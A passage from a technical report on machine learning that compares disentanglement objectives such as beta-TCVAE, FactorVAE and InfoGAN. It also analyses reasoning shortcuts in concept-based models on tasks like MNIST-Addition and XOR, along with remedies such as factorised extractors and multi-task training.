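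TC(z) ≈ E[log (D(z) / (1 − D(z)))].

In the example where both variables encode the red light, the unshuffled codes are (0,0) and (1,1), each half the time. After shuffling, all four combinations are equally common. The best possible discriminator therefore gives (0,0) and (1,1) a probability of 2/3 of being unshuffled. That is odds of 2 to 1, and log 2 ≈ 0.69 is the total correlation in the table. If the variables were independent, shuffling would not change the distribution of codes, D would be ½ everywhere, and the estimate would be zero.

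Kim and Mnih found that FactorVAE's discriminator consistently underestimated the total correlation, but the true value still fell during training. The discriminator also has to keep training as the encoder changes. Chen and colleagues found that FactorVAE performed poorly with fully connected layers, and they trained it for twice as many iterations as beta-TCVAE.

If a concept-based model has only a few discrete concepts, the engineer can compute the total correlation directly, without either estimator. With two digits, the engineer multiplies each of the first digit's ten probabilities by each of the second's for every training pair, averages the resulting 10 × 10 tables over a batch, and computes the total correlation from the average. A small batch makes independent digits look slightly dependent by chance. With 500 pairs and confident predictions, this error is about 81/(2 × 500) ≈ 0.08.

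### InfoGAN

InfoGAN starts from a code and produces an image, whereas an autoencoder starts from an image. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), a different group from the one behind β-TCVAE, introduced it in *InfoGAN* as an extension of the generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of two networks. The generator G turns random noise into an image, and the discriminator D receives real and generated images and estimates the probability that each is real. The discriminator here classifies images, while FactorVAE's classifies codes. Training raises

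V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

with respect to D and lowers it with respect to G, so the generated images become harder to distinguish from real ones.

An ordinary GAN can use its noise vector z in any way that produces realistic images, so a single number in z need not correspond to anything recognisable. InfoGAN divides the generator's input into noise z and a structured code c. For MNIST, c has one variable with ten equally likely values and two continuous variables between −1 and 1, while z has 62 variables. Since the generator could ignore c, InfoGAN adds a reward for the mutual information between c and the generated image.

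Computing this directly would require P(c | x), the true probability of each code given the image. InfoGAN approximates it with another network, Q(c | x). With x = G(z, c) and H for entropy,

I(c; x) = H(c) − H(c | x) ≥ H(c) + E[log Q(c | x)].

The inequality holds because the two sides differ by the average divergence of Q from P, which can't be negative. As Q gets closer to P, the bound approaches the mutual information.

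For the ten-valued variable, a training step works as follows:

1. The program draws a value, such as c = 7, together with random noise, and the generator produces an image from them.
2. Q receives only the image and outputs ten probabilities. If the seventh value gets 0.9, the loss for this image is −log 0.9 ≈ 0.11.
3. The gradient of this loss changes both Q and the generator, so Q gets better at recognising the code and the generator makes it easier to recognise.
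4. Separately, the discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, and the generator learns to make this harder.

The entropy H(c) is log 10 ≈ 2.30, which is the most information the image can carry about the code c. Chen and colleagues report that on MNIST the bound quickly reached about 2.30, so Q recovered the code almost perfectly. When they trained an ordinary GAN with the same kind of Q but no reward for using the code, the images carried little information about the code.

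### From Q to a concept extractor

After training, an engineer can give Q a real image. Q outputs ten probabilities, in the same form as the output of the digit classifier in MNIST-Addition, so it can serve as a concept extractor. *Towards Grounding Conceptual Spaces in Neural Representations* (2017) describes this use, in which one network generates images from interpretable dimensions and another extracts those dimensions from data.

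InfoGAN's weak point is that Q learns to recover c only from generated images, because real images have no known code to compare its output with. In most experiments Q shares its convolutional layers with the discriminator, which does receive real images, but the loss for recovering c never uses them. If the generator never produces a 7 with a crossbar, Q is never trained to classify one.

This transfer can work well on MNIST. Chen and colleagues matched each of the ten values to a digit and used the result to classify MNIST digits, with an error rate of 5%. The digits are a natural way to divide the images into ten groups, since there are ten of them, they differ abruptly in shape, and they are about equally common. The continuous variables captured rotation and width.

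InfoGAN's training objective can't determine which value stands for which digit. If we swap the values 3 and 8 in both the generator's input and Q's output, the model produces the same images with the same probabilities and has the same loss. The same is true for any renaming of the values, because they are all equally likely under P(c). The names come only from the matching step, which uses digit labels.

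As with reconstruction, a learned inference layer can adapt to these unnamed groups, but with a fixed addition rule, the sum labels must cover enough digit pairs to determine which digit each group represents.

InfoGAN's results also depend on the choice of P(c). If the generator reproduces the data faithfully, a yes-or-no variable that is on half the time can't match a concept that appears in 1% of images. It would have to encode something more common, or a mixture. The engineer therefore needs to know roughly how many values each concept has and how often each value occurs. Higgins and colleagues criticise InfoGAN for this dependence on prior knowledge. A VAE can leave spare latent variables at the prior, so it needs less advance knowledge of the number of factors.

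Kim and Mnih reran InfoGAN on MNIST with the original settings and got worse results. In every run, the discriminator eventually classified all images as real, so they had to stop training early. Before that point, the ten-valued variable often grouped different digits together, and changing the continuous variables also changed the digit. When they encoded an image with Q, kept the resulting code fixed and varied the noise, the digit often changed. Part of its identity was therefore in the noise, much as an autoencoder can store a digit's identity in its style code. A more stable type of GAN prevented the discriminator's failure but not the mixing. The 5% error rate is therefore better read as what InfoGAN can achieve on MNIST than as the typical result of one run.

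### Compared with a plain autoencoder

| | Plain autoencoder | β-TCVAE | InfoGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| What training rewards | accurate reconstruction of the image | accurate reconstruction, independent variables and closeness to the prior | realistic images from which Q can recover the code |
| Discrete concepts | possible if the encoder outputs probabilities for each value | a poor fit for the usual normal variables | a natural fit, since the code can have discrete values |
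| Real images encoded during training | yes | yes | no, only the discriminator receives them |
| Typical training failures | the style code carries the concepts, or the decoder neglects small objects | some variables carry no information, or factors with little effect on the pixels disappear | the discriminator stops working, or the noise carries the concepts |

VAEs and InfoGAN differ on discrete concepts because of where gradients have to pass. A VAE's encoder determines the code, so gradients must pass through the step that samples it. This is easy when the code is continuous and computed as μ + σε, but not when it jumps from "square" to "oval". InfoGAN samples the code before any network runs, so no gradient needs to pass through the sampling. Kim and Mnih found that neither β-VAE nor FactorVAE reliably captured the three-valued shape in the 2D dataset, which they attribute partly to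 the normal latent variables. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) combines a FactorVAE-style penalty with discrete codes, whose values come from a codebook shared by all latent variables.

A concept-based model with few combinations of concept values can also avoid the problem by averaging the reconstruction loss over all of them during training instead of sampling one. The penalty still splits into three terms when the concepts are discrete, because the derivation assumes only that the variables are independent under the prior.

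The third row of the table affects how an engineer would add the label loss. β-TCVAE already encodes each training image, so the inference layer can use its concepts directly. With InfoGAN, the engineer would also have to pass real images through Q and train it on their labels. Q would then be learning from real images for the first time, but only from their labels, which on SumParity give only the parity.

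## What disentanglement objectives recover and where they fail

β-TCVAE favors codes with independent dimensions, and InfoGAN favors codes that are easy to recover from the image, but a code can have both properties and still mix the concepts. If the true concepts are independent and all their combinations are equally common, neither objective distinguishes a code that mixes the concepts from one that separates them. Unequal frequencies can give the separated code a better score. When the true concepts are correlated, β-TCVAE's total correlation penalty lowers the score of a code that recovers them.

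### A rotation that the objective can't detect

Suppose the images in a dataset vary in only two ways, the size z₁ and the brightness z₂ of an object, and that both are independent standard normal variables. An encoder could output these two values. It could also output

w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and w₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2,

which rotates the plane by 45 degrees. Both new variables have variance 1 and their covariance is zero. Since they are jointly normal, they are also independent, so w has exactly the same distribution as z. A decoder that first rotates the plane back draws the same images. But now a change in size alone changes both variables, so neither of them means size or brightness.

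Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this problem arises for any two or more independent latent variables with a probability density, not only normal ones. For any such variables z, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, but almost everywhere each output of f depends on every input. The proof replaces each variable with its percentile, converts the percentiles into normal variables, rotates those so that every output mixes every input, and undoes the first two steps.

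Models with latent variables z and f(z) therefore generate the same images with the same probabilities. A method that uses only the images must return the same code for both. If that code is disentangled with respect to z, meaning that each learned variable depends on exactly one true factor, then it is entangled with respect to f(z). The argument applies to InfoGAN as well as the VAEs because the same construction can mix its uniform continuous variables.

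The theorem rules out a guarantee of disentanglement that rests on independence alone, without assumptions about both the model and the data. Because it concerns arbitrary data, it doesn't imply that disentanglement must fail on any particular dataset. Locatello and colleagues point out that real data may have structure that a suitable model could exploit.

### Equal and unequal frequencies

The theorem doesn't apply directly to discrete concepts because they have no density, but we can count the possible maps instead. Three independent bits, each equal to 1 with probability 1/2, have eight combinations, each with probability 1/8. A one-to-one map from these combinations to themselves only rearranges them, so they stay equally likely, and the three output bits are again fair and independent. This holds for all 8! = 40,320 such maps, of which only 3! × 2³ = 48 are reorderings and flips of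 the original bits.

In a three-bit version of β-TCVAE, all 40,320 codes have the same mutual information (3 bits), total correlation (zero) and dimension-wise divergence. The InfoGAN objective with three fair bits as the code doesn't favor any of them either, because Q can recover the code from the generator's output under any assignment. A total correlation penalty therefore removes none of the 576 XOR maps that labels and reconstruction leave, even though only 24 of them keep the bits separate.

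Now suppose a car's training images come from a busy crossing, where 70% of the frames contain a red light and 60% contain a pedestrian, independently of each other. The four scenes then have different probabilities.

| Scene | Probability |
|---|---|
| Red light and pedestrian | 0.42 |
| Red light only | 0.28 |
| Pedestrian only | 0.18 |
| Clear road | 0.12 |

Two bits are independent exactly when P(1,1) × P(0,0) = P(1,0) × P(0,1). The true concepts satisfy this, since 0.42 × 0.12 = 0.28 × 0.18. A one-to-one map reassigns these four probabilities to the four outputs, and the output bits stay independent only if 0.42 and 0.12 go to outputs that differ in both bits. Pairing 0.42 with 0.28 or 0.18 makes the two products differ. Each of the three pairings accounts for 8 of the 24 one-to-one maps, so 8 maps keep the outputs independent. Reordering and flipping the two bits gives 2! × 2² = 8 maps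 that all keep independence, so these are the same 8.

This helps with the stop-or-go task. At the busy crossing, six maps fit the labels and allow reconstruction, but only two of them, the identity and the swap of the two outputs, have a total correlation of zero. A learned inference layer can undo the swap, but with a fixed rule the swap is still a shortcut.

The engineer could also remove the swap by using the frequencies themselves. Suppose InfoGAN's first code bit is 1 with probability 0.7 and its second with probability 0.6, so that the four code values all have different probabilities. If the generator reproduces the data and its noise doesn't affect the scene, it has to match each code value to the scene with the same probability, which leaves only the identity mapping. However, knowing the frequencies this accurately would probably require annotation.

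The result is similar for three bits. If the XOR bits are independent and equal 1 with probabilities 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, the only one-to-one remappings of the bit strings that keep the bits independent are the 48 combinations of reorderings and flips. Only 24 of those preserve the parity labels.

The penalty's preference is weak, however. At the busy crossing, two of the four maps it removes have a total correlation of 0.114 bits, and the other two have only 0.024 bits. By comparison, a code that stores one fair bit twice has a total correlation of 1 bit, about forty times the smaller value. One of the two maps with the smaller value keeps "red light" correct but turns on "pedestrian" whenever there is either a red light or a pedestrian, but not both. Even a small difference decides the outcome at the optimum, but changes in the reconstruction loss could easily mask it during training.

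### When the true concepts are correlated

In MNIST-EvenOdd, the digits in a pair depend strongly on each other, since only 16 of the 100 ordered pairs occur. If these are equally common, a pair has an entropy of log₂ 16 = 4 bits. In either position, six digits have a frequency of 1/8 and the other four (0, 2, 5 and 7) have a frequency of 1/16, so a single digit has an entropy of 3.25 bits. The total correlation of the correct digits is therefore 3.25 + 3.25 − 4 = 2.5 bits.

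Wrong readings can do much better. All four readings in the table give the correct sum for every training pair.

| Reading | Information about the pair | Total correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct digits | 4 bits | 2.5 bits |
| Even and odd digits swapped | 4 bits | 2.5 bits |
| Only the values 3, 5 and 7 | 2.5 bits | 0.62 bits |
| First value always 6, second value 0, 4 or 6 | 1.5 bits | 0 bits |

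The swap ties with the correct reading because renaming a variable's values never changes total correlation. The third row is one of the collapsed readings that DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks appeared to learn from the labels alone. The last row, which needs an extractor that processes both images together, has the best possible total correlation because a constant is independent of everything.

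The reconstruction loss, by contrast, favours the correct reading, but a large enough β outweighs it. If the prior treats all ten digit values as equally likely, the three penalties of β-TCVAE at β = 1 add up to the same total for every deterministic reading. The correct reading then has the better overall loss because it gives the decoder 1.5 more bits about the pair than the collapsed reading's values 3, 5 and 7 do. Each unit of β above 1 adds 2.5 bits to the correct reading's penalty and 0.62 bits to the collapsed reading's. The collapsed reading therefore has the better overall loss once β is above about 1.8, and Chen and colleagues recommend raising β well above 1.

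This threshold assumes an ideal decoder, which loses only 1.5 bits when it has to guess between digits. A pixel-by-pixel decoder loses much more, so the collapse might need a far larger β in practice. Increasing β would still shift the objective away from the correct digits and toward the collapsed ones.

Correlated concepts are common outside digit puzzles. For example, pedestrians tend to cross where there are traffic lights. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, found high correlations between the annotated concepts in CUB, a dataset of bird photographs often used to test concept bottleneck models. An engineer could resample the training data to make the concepts independent, but only if someone has already annotated them and the data contain enough different combinations. MNIST-EvenOdd doesn't contain enough.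 No reweighting of its 16 pairs can make the digits independent and still include every digit, because 0 never appears with 1.

### An experiment with 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues also tested how well disentanglement methods work in practice. They trained six VAE variants, including β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, on seven image datasets, using six preset regularisation strengths per variant and 50 random seeds per strength, for a total of 12,600 models. Every model had the same convolutional architecture with ten latent variables and trained for 300,000 steps. The researchers then scored each model with six disentanglement metrics, which compare the learned variables with the true factors.

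On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and Locatello and colleagues attribute the remaining 41% to the random seed. In many cases, a run with a bad setting and a good seed scored higher than one with a good setting and a bad seed. The share explained by the method also varied widely between datasets. For one metric, it was 1% on images of cars and 89% on shapes against backgrounds cut from Munch's *The Scream*.

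Someone training a single model would therefore need a way to recognise the good runs. The researchers tried four scores that need no annotation: the reconstruction error, the VAE penalty, the VAE's lower bound and the estimated total correlation. None reliably indicated which models were disentangled.

They also tried reusing the setting that had done best on one seed. It matched or beat a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time on the same dataset and metric, 59.3% when the dataset was chosen at random, and 54.9%, little better than chance, when both were. Even the 80.7% result required annotated factors for that dataset.

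For β-VAE and β-TCVAE, a higher β lowered the total correlation of the sampled codes but raised that of the encoder's means. This matters particularly for concept extractors because the penalty applies to the samples, whereas people normally use the means as the representation. For example, suppose that two latent variables both have a mean of 0.1s, where s is a standard normal property of the image, and a standard deviation of about 1. The samples are mostly noise, so their correlation is only about 0.01, while the correlation of the means is exactly 1. An engineer who monitors the training penalty would see two nearly independent variables and then use two copies of the same one. It's safer to compute the total correlation on the values that the inference layer receives.

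The experiment also weakens a practical argument for disentanglement, that it should reduce the number of labels needed later. The researchers trained classifiers to recover the true factors from each representation, using either 100 or 10,000 labelled examples. Representations with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably lose less accuracy when only 100 examples were used instead of 10,000. The researchers caution that better disentangled models might give a different result.

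The study didn't include InfoGAN, and it used a batch size of 64 for β-TCVAE, where the original used 2,048 (although small batches had made little difference in the original experiments). Most of the images were synthetic, and the factors were independent and uniformly distributed. In such data all combinations are equally common, so independence can't single out the true factors, just as with the fair bits. Any disentanglement the models achieved must have come from something else, such as the architecture or the encoder's noise. The objective might matter more on data where the factors are independent but their values aren't equally common.

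Later scores suggest that the choice between β-VAE and β-TCVAE, the two best-known objectives, still makes little difference. *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations* (2026) uses both as baselines. On one benchmark, β-TCVAE has a disentanglement score of 0.6 ± 0.2 and β-VAE 0.64 ± 0.09. On another, they score 0.35 ± 0.04 and 0.31 ± 0.05 respectively. β-TCVAE did reconstruct the images better on the first benchmark (40.8 against 38.9 decibels), as its design should allow. Such scores also depend on the metric. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), an extended report on the large experiment, found that the metrics don't always agree on what counts as disentangled.

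### Comparisons with concept-based models

*Is Disentanglement All You Need?* (Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues, 2021) compared three ways to obtain concepts on two datasets of simple synthetic shapes. The first was a concept bottleneck model trained with concept labels. The second was a weakly supervised VAE, which learned from pairs of images that differed in only a few concepts. The third, CME, trained an ordinary classifier on the task labels and then used a small annotated sample to read the concepts from the classifier's hidden layers.

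The bottleneck model and the VAE both needed labels for almost 40% of the training data to get above 60% average concept accuracy, though the bottleneck model needed fewer labels overall. The VAE also favoured concepts that change many pixels, which the researchers call "loud". In one test, they limited an object's position to four values along each axis. The VAE learned the other concepts, such as shape and scale, much worse when these positions were far apart than when they were adjacent. The bottleneck model was far less sensitive to the spacing. A pixel loss neglects a small traffic light for the same reason that the VAE favours loud concepts.

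CME's results come closest to a reasoning shortcut. Its underlying classifier was trained on three tasks: naming the shape, deciding whether it was a heart, and computing an XOR of two yes-or-no facts about shape and scale. With 500 annotated examples, CME did well on all three tasks, but its concept accuracy fell as the task labels carried less information about the concepts. A classifier can recognise hearts without distinguishing squares from ellipses, much as a parity model can treat a 2 and an 8 alike.

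Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared a wider range of models, including ordinary VAEs, β-VAEs, two weakly supervised VAEs and several concept-based models. They measured impurity, which is the information a learned concept contains about other concepts. They trained small networks to predict every true concept from each learned concept, then compared the results with predictions made from the corresponding true concept. Correlation in the data alone therefore doesn't count as impurity.

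Bottleneck models trained with concept labels had the purest individual concepts. Two models that learned concepts only from task labels, one of them the self-explaining network SENN, did worse than some of the VAEs, although the VAEs received no task labels. So a generative objective can separate concepts better than task labels do. Surprisingly, the unsupervised VAEs sometimes had purer individual concepts than the weakly supervised ones, but the ranking reversed for sets of concepts.

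They also showed that a good disentanglement score can be misleading. They constructed a code with five yes-or-no concepts in which each output was close to 0 or 1, matching its concept, but its exact value also encoded the other four. Their impurity score rose from 4.7% for a clean code to 22.6% for this one. The mutual information gap, a common disentanglement metric, was 99.93% for both. Another common metric, DCI disentanglement, fell only from 99.99% to 99.50%. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) relies on DCI to measure whether learned concepts are disentangled, so a high score there does not rule out leaks through small differences in the outputs.

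Combining a disentanglement objective with concept labels can work better than using either alone. *GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022) added concept labels and a classifier to a β-VAE and compared the result with concept bottleneck models that used the same labels. The tests covered three datasets, each with five amounts of concept supervision, from 1% to 100% of the training examples. The GlanceNets' concepts matched the true factors better in 13 of the 15 cases, and their label accuracy was comparable in 14. This is the best evidence here that a disentanglement objective can improve a concept-based model. But all these models had some concept labels, and the paper states that unsupervised training can't achieve the match. It left β-TCVAE to future work.

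Their other experiments show that the objective doesn't protect against combinations missing from the training data. They trained models on shapes that hardly changed position and then tested whether the learned concepts revealed the position when it did vary. On their scale, where 0% means no better than chance, the leak was 80% for the bottleneck model and 98% for the β-VAE. The full GlanceNet avoided the problem by rejecting unfamiliar images, a step separate from the disentanglement objective.

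None of these comparisons involves a task whose reasoning shortcuts have been counted, and none tests β-TCVAE or InfoGAN against a plain reconstruction loss inside a concept-based model. Newer work on disentanglement usually uses only disentanglement benchmarks. For example, *Denoising Multi-Beta VAE* (2025) compares its method with β-TCVAE and an InfoGAN variant using disentanglement scores on images of cars, simple shapes and a robot arm. We therefore don't know whether either objective reduces shortcuts in practice. MNIST-EvenOdd and a version of XOR with unequal bits would be good first tests because they take little compute and the counts above predict opposite results for them.

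### Breaking the symmetry with a second variable

The impossibility theorem assumes that the latent variables have one fixed distribution. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) proves more generally that models with such an unconditional prior aren't identifiable, and proposes iVAE, a model whose prior depends on an additional observed variable u. For an image, u could be its timestamp, the previous frames or a matching sound recording. The latent variables need to be independent only given u.

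The size and brightness example shows why this helps. Suppose that size has variance 4 and brightness has variance 1 by day, and that these variances are swapped at night. If the dataset has equal numbers of day and night images, the rotated variables w₁ and w₂ are uncorrelated over the whole dataset. Within each group, however, their covariance is half the difference between the two variances, which gives a correlation of −0.6 by day and +0.6 at night. Requiring independence within each group would therefore rule out the rotation.

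Not every auxiliary variable is this informative. If size and brightness both had variance 4 by day and 1 at night, the rotation would remain undetectable. The guarantee also depends on the conditions. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022), which summarises this line of work, describes an early result that recovers the latent variables up to a linear transformation. A rotation is a linear transformation, so an engineer would need a stronger result to separate the concepts.

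For the tasks in this report, the label does not work as the auxiliary variable u, even though every training image already has one, because the true concepts are usually dependent once the label is fixed. If the parity of three bits is known, any two of them determine the third, which gives a total correlation of 1 bit. If the sum of two digits is known, one digit determines the other. The auxiliary variable has to come from outside the rule that maps concepts to labels. For driving scenes, it could be the location or the time of day, as long as lights and pedestrians are independent at a given place and hour.

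### Help from the encoder's noise

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* notes that Rolinek and colleagues, among others, showed that if the prior has equal variance in all directions, rotating the latent space does not change the VAE objective. The encoder's independent noise can remove this ambiguity even without an auxiliary variable, and may be one reason for β-VAE's success.

Suppose that small errors in size change many pixels and small errors in brightness change few. The best encoder might then use a standard deviation of σ₁ = 0.1 for size and σ₂ = 0.5 for brightness. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the ideal noise would be correlated between the two variables, which the encoder can't produce. If the decoder is roughly linear, the closest independent noise makes the VAE's lower bound worse by

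log [(σ₁² + σ₂²) / (2σ₁σ₂)] = log 2.6 ≈ 0.96

per image. That is a far stronger preference than the 0.017 (0.024 bits) that separated the codes at the busy crossing.

This preference depends on the precision the decoder needs, not on the concept names. The formula gives zero when σ₁ = σ₂. For instance, an object's horizontal and vertical positions affect the pixels about equally, so the noise does little to separate them. A discrete extractor that gives one output probability 1 has no such noise. *Embrace the Gap* (2022) connects VAEs with independent mechanism analysis, which assumes that factors influence the data in separate ways. That assumption can be wrong, for example when a lamp's brightness and position both change the same shadows.

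### Matching the learned variables to named concepts

Even when a learned code is perfectly disentangled, its variables still have to be matched to concepts. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane, 2025) addresses this step. It builds on causal representation learning, a family of methods that use information such as changes over time to recover factors that may be causally linked. The paper assumes that such a method has already recovered each factor, up to the order of the factors and a separate transformation of each factor's values.

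Their procedure predicts each annotated concept from all the learned variables by linear regression. A penalty called the Group Lasso treats all the coefficients of one learned variable as a group and pushes whole groups to zero. The procedure then chooses the one-to-one matching with the largest remaining coefficients. If the relationship is linear, a theorem gives how many annotated examples are enough to find the right variable with high probability. A second version handles other relationships, but its guarantee holds only as the number of examples approaches infinity.

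For example, suppose each of ten concepts is proportional to one learned variable, everything is scaled to a standard deviation of about 1, and the annotation noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the correlations between the learned variables are at most 0.036, the theorem guarantees a correct matching with 95% probability from about 2,500 annotated examples. Doubling the noise quadruples this number. The guarantee is probably very conservative, because Fokkema and colleagues report good results with few labels on synthetic data and images, even when the learned variables were not fully disentangled.

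The limit on correlations is the more serious restriction. Causal representation learning allows dependent factors, but this theorem requires all correlations between learned variables to be below 1/14, or about 0.07. The two digits in MNIST-EvenOdd have a correlation of −0.71, about ten times the limit in magnitude.

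## Restricting the extractor or adding tasks

A disentanglement loss discourages a model from mixing concepts but doesn't prevent it. An extractor that applies one network to each object separately cannot mix the concepts of different objects. With complete training data, this design removes every shortcut from three-bit XOR and MNIST-Addition. Where it isn't enough, adding a second task that uses the same concepts can remove some or all of the remaining shortcuts.

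### One network for each object

An unrestricted extractor for MNIST-Addition receives both images, so the digit it predicts for the first image can depend on the second. A factorised extractor receives one image and outputs one digit, and the model runs it once on each image. Its concept map has the form α(g₁, g₂) = (a(g₁), a(g₂)), where a maps single digits to single digits. This restriction reduces the number of possible concept maps from 10²⁰⁰ (digit pairs to digit pairs) to 10¹⁰ (digits to digits).

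Marconato and colleagues (2023) call this restriction "disentanglement". The word is confusing here because β-TCVAE adds a penalty to the training loss, whereas this restriction is built into the architecture and holds whatever weights the network learns. It prevents the other image from influencing how the network reads a digit, but it doesn't ensure that the reading is correct.

For XOR with three bits, an unrestricted extractor has 65,536 label-consistent maps. If each bit has its own network, each network can keep its bit, flip it, always output 0 or always output 1, which gives 4³ = 64 maps. A constant output never works, because changing that bit changes the true parity but not the prediction. So each network must keep or flip its bit, and the number of flips must be even. That leaves four maps, one with no flips and three that flip two of the bits. If all three positions share one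 network, it flips either every bit or none. Flipping all three changes the parity, so only the identity remains.

| Extractor | XOR, three bits | XOR, two bits | MNIST-Addition, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 65,536 | 16 | about 5 × 10⁷⁸ |
| Separate network for each position | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| One shared network | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The 2026 overview uses the two-bit version to show that sharing a network across bits does not always rule out shortcuts. Flipping both bits leaves their XOR unchanged, so a shared network that flips every bit still gives the correct XOR. The same is true for any even number of bits.

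If separate networks read the two digits in an addition task, one could add a constant and the other subtract it without changing the sum. When the data include every pair of digits, that constant must be zero because both outputs must stay between 0 and 9. A shared network needs far less data. If a(c) is its output for digit c, a pair of equal digits gives 2a(c) = 2c, so a(c) = c.

Marconato and colleagues also trained factorised extractors in the XOR and MNIST-Addition experiments described earlier. They again kept 30 models per system that fitted the labels almost perfectly.

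| Share of models with a shortcut | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, unrestricted | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| XOR, factorised | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST-Addition, unrestricted | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% |
| MNIST-Addition, factorised | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Exactly 30 models can't give a share of 82.9%, so that entry probably comes from a slightly larger number. Given the counts, zeros are expected for models that fit the labels. Because the researchers discarded the other runs, the table doesn't show how often a factorised extractor fits the labels. The factorised XOR extractor was also only a linear layer with a weight and a bias, so it is a weak test of how larger networks train.

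### When digit pairs are missing

A shared network can learn the right concepts even when the data lack some combinations. For three-bit XOR, Marconato and colleagues show that two of the eight combinations are enough. The parity of 000 fixes a(0) = 0, and the parity of 001 then fixes a(1) = 1.

Larger gaps can remove the guarantee. On MNIST-EvenOdd, for example, a shared classifier still has 36 label-consistent maps. For sums of two digits, an engineer can work out by hand which pairs matter. Let e(d) = a(d) − d be the error on digit d. The model gets the sum of c and d right only if the two errors cancel, so that e(c) + e(d) = 0.

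The training pairs form a graph, with a point for each digit and a line joining the digits in each pair. The error changes sign along every line. If a path returns to its starting digit after an odd number of lines, the error there equals its own negative and must be zero. Every digit connected to that one also has zero error. The shortest such path is a pair of equal digits, which joins a digit to itself, and the full dataset has one for each digit.

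The even digits in MNIST-EvenOdd form the chain 0–6–4–8–2, which has no loop, so the extractor can misread all five together without changing any training sum, as long as each reading stays between 0 and 9. Adding the pair 0 + 4 would close a loop of three lines and fix all five digits, but adding 0 + 8 would close a loop of four and not help, because all six possible readings of the even digits, including the correct one, already give that sum correctly. An engineer who can collect only one new combination should therefore draw the graph before choosing it.

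Complete data and a shared network still fail if the rule is too coarse, as on MNIST-SumParity.

### A second task on the same concepts

Another remedy is multi-task training, in which one extractor feeds several inference layers, each with its own rule and labels. Marconato and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to training on a single task whose rule is the conjunction of the separate rules. The joint loss is an average of the losses for the individual tasks, and it reaches its minimum only if every one of them does. A concept map therefore survives only if it gives the right label for every task:

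N = Σ over α in A of 1[βₜ*(α(g)) = βₜ*(g) for every g in the support and every task t],

where βₜ* is the rule for task t.

For the car that stops for red lights and pedestrians, the labels alone leave 27 maps for an unrestricted extractor. Suppose the same scenes also have labels for an ambulance in an emergency, which stops only for pedestrians. The clear road and the red light alone then each have a unique pair of labels, and only the two scenes with a pedestrian share a pair, so 2² = 4 maps remain. In all four, the "pedestrian" output is correct in every scene. The "red light" output can be wrong only when there is a pedestrian, in which case both vehicles stop whether or not the light is red.

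MNIST-AddMul tests this idea with a training set of 1,680 examples that contain only three digit pairs, (0,1), (0,2) and (1,3). The model predicts each pair's sum, product or both. The sums are consistent only with the identity and the shortcut described earlier, which maps 1 to 0 and 3 to 4, among other errors.

The products force a(0) = 0 and require a(1) × a(3) = 3, so the model can swap 1 and 3. They don't constrain the 2, since it occurs only with a 0. With ten possible values for the 2, there are 2 × 10 = 20 maps. The paper counts eight because it allows only four values for the 2. Only the identity satisfies both tasks, because the shortcut for sums would turn 1 × 3 into 0 × 4.

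The table gives average F1 scores over ten runs, first for the labels and then for the digits. All models used a factorised extractor.

| Training labels | Maps that fit | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2 | 68.1 / 0.0 | 99.5 / 0.0 | 67.4 / 0.0 |
| Product | 20 | 100.0 / 37.6 | 100.0 / 76.1 | 98.1 / 78.1 |
| Both | 1 | 100.0 / 99.8 | 100.0 / 99.8 | 98.3 / 98.3 |

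The errors on products match the derivation. Models trained with the semantic loss or Logic Tensor Networks never classified the 2 correctly, and the best DeepProbLog run got only the 0 right.

The two low scores for sums are harder to explain. They are close to two thirds, the expected score for a model that gets one of the three sums wrong. If the code allowed only the values 0 to 3, as the paper assumes in its count for products, the shortcut could not map 3 to 4 and would miss the sum 1 + 3. But then the identity would be the only map that fits the sums, and training would have failed to find it. This explanation is a guess, because the paper describes a network with ten outputs.

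Sums and products work well together because the sum s and product p of two numbers determine the numbers, as the solutions of t² − st + p = 0, but not their order. If a digit occurs with two different partners, as 0 does with 1 and 2 in MNIST-AddMul, the model can identify it as the one both pairs share. By the same reasoning, adding product labels to MNIST-EvenOdd would reduce its 36 maps to one without new images.

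In the 2026 overview's example, the training set contains only a 4 with a 5 and a 3 with a 2, and a shared classifier has 60 maps that fit the sums. The overview states that adding products as a task leaves only the identity map. This overlooks order, because swapping 4 with 5, or 2 with 3, changes neither the sums nor the products.

| Labels for the two pairs | Maps that fit |
|---|---|
| Sum | 60 |
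| Sum, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| Sum and product | 4 |
| All three | 1 |

It is therefore also worth counting the shortcuts before collecting labels for a second task. Adding a task takes the least work when the labels already exist, for instance because a company logs several decisions about the same scenes. It is impossible when nobody can name another decision that depends on the same concepts and separates the confused ones. The evidence also comes from a small task with four digits. On MNIST-EvenOdd, training often missed the right map even when concept labels had ruled out every other map.

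### From label errors to concept errors

The counts apply to models that fit the labels perfectly, but a trained model might get 1% of its labels wrong. Statistical learning theory addresses how many concepts can then be wrong.

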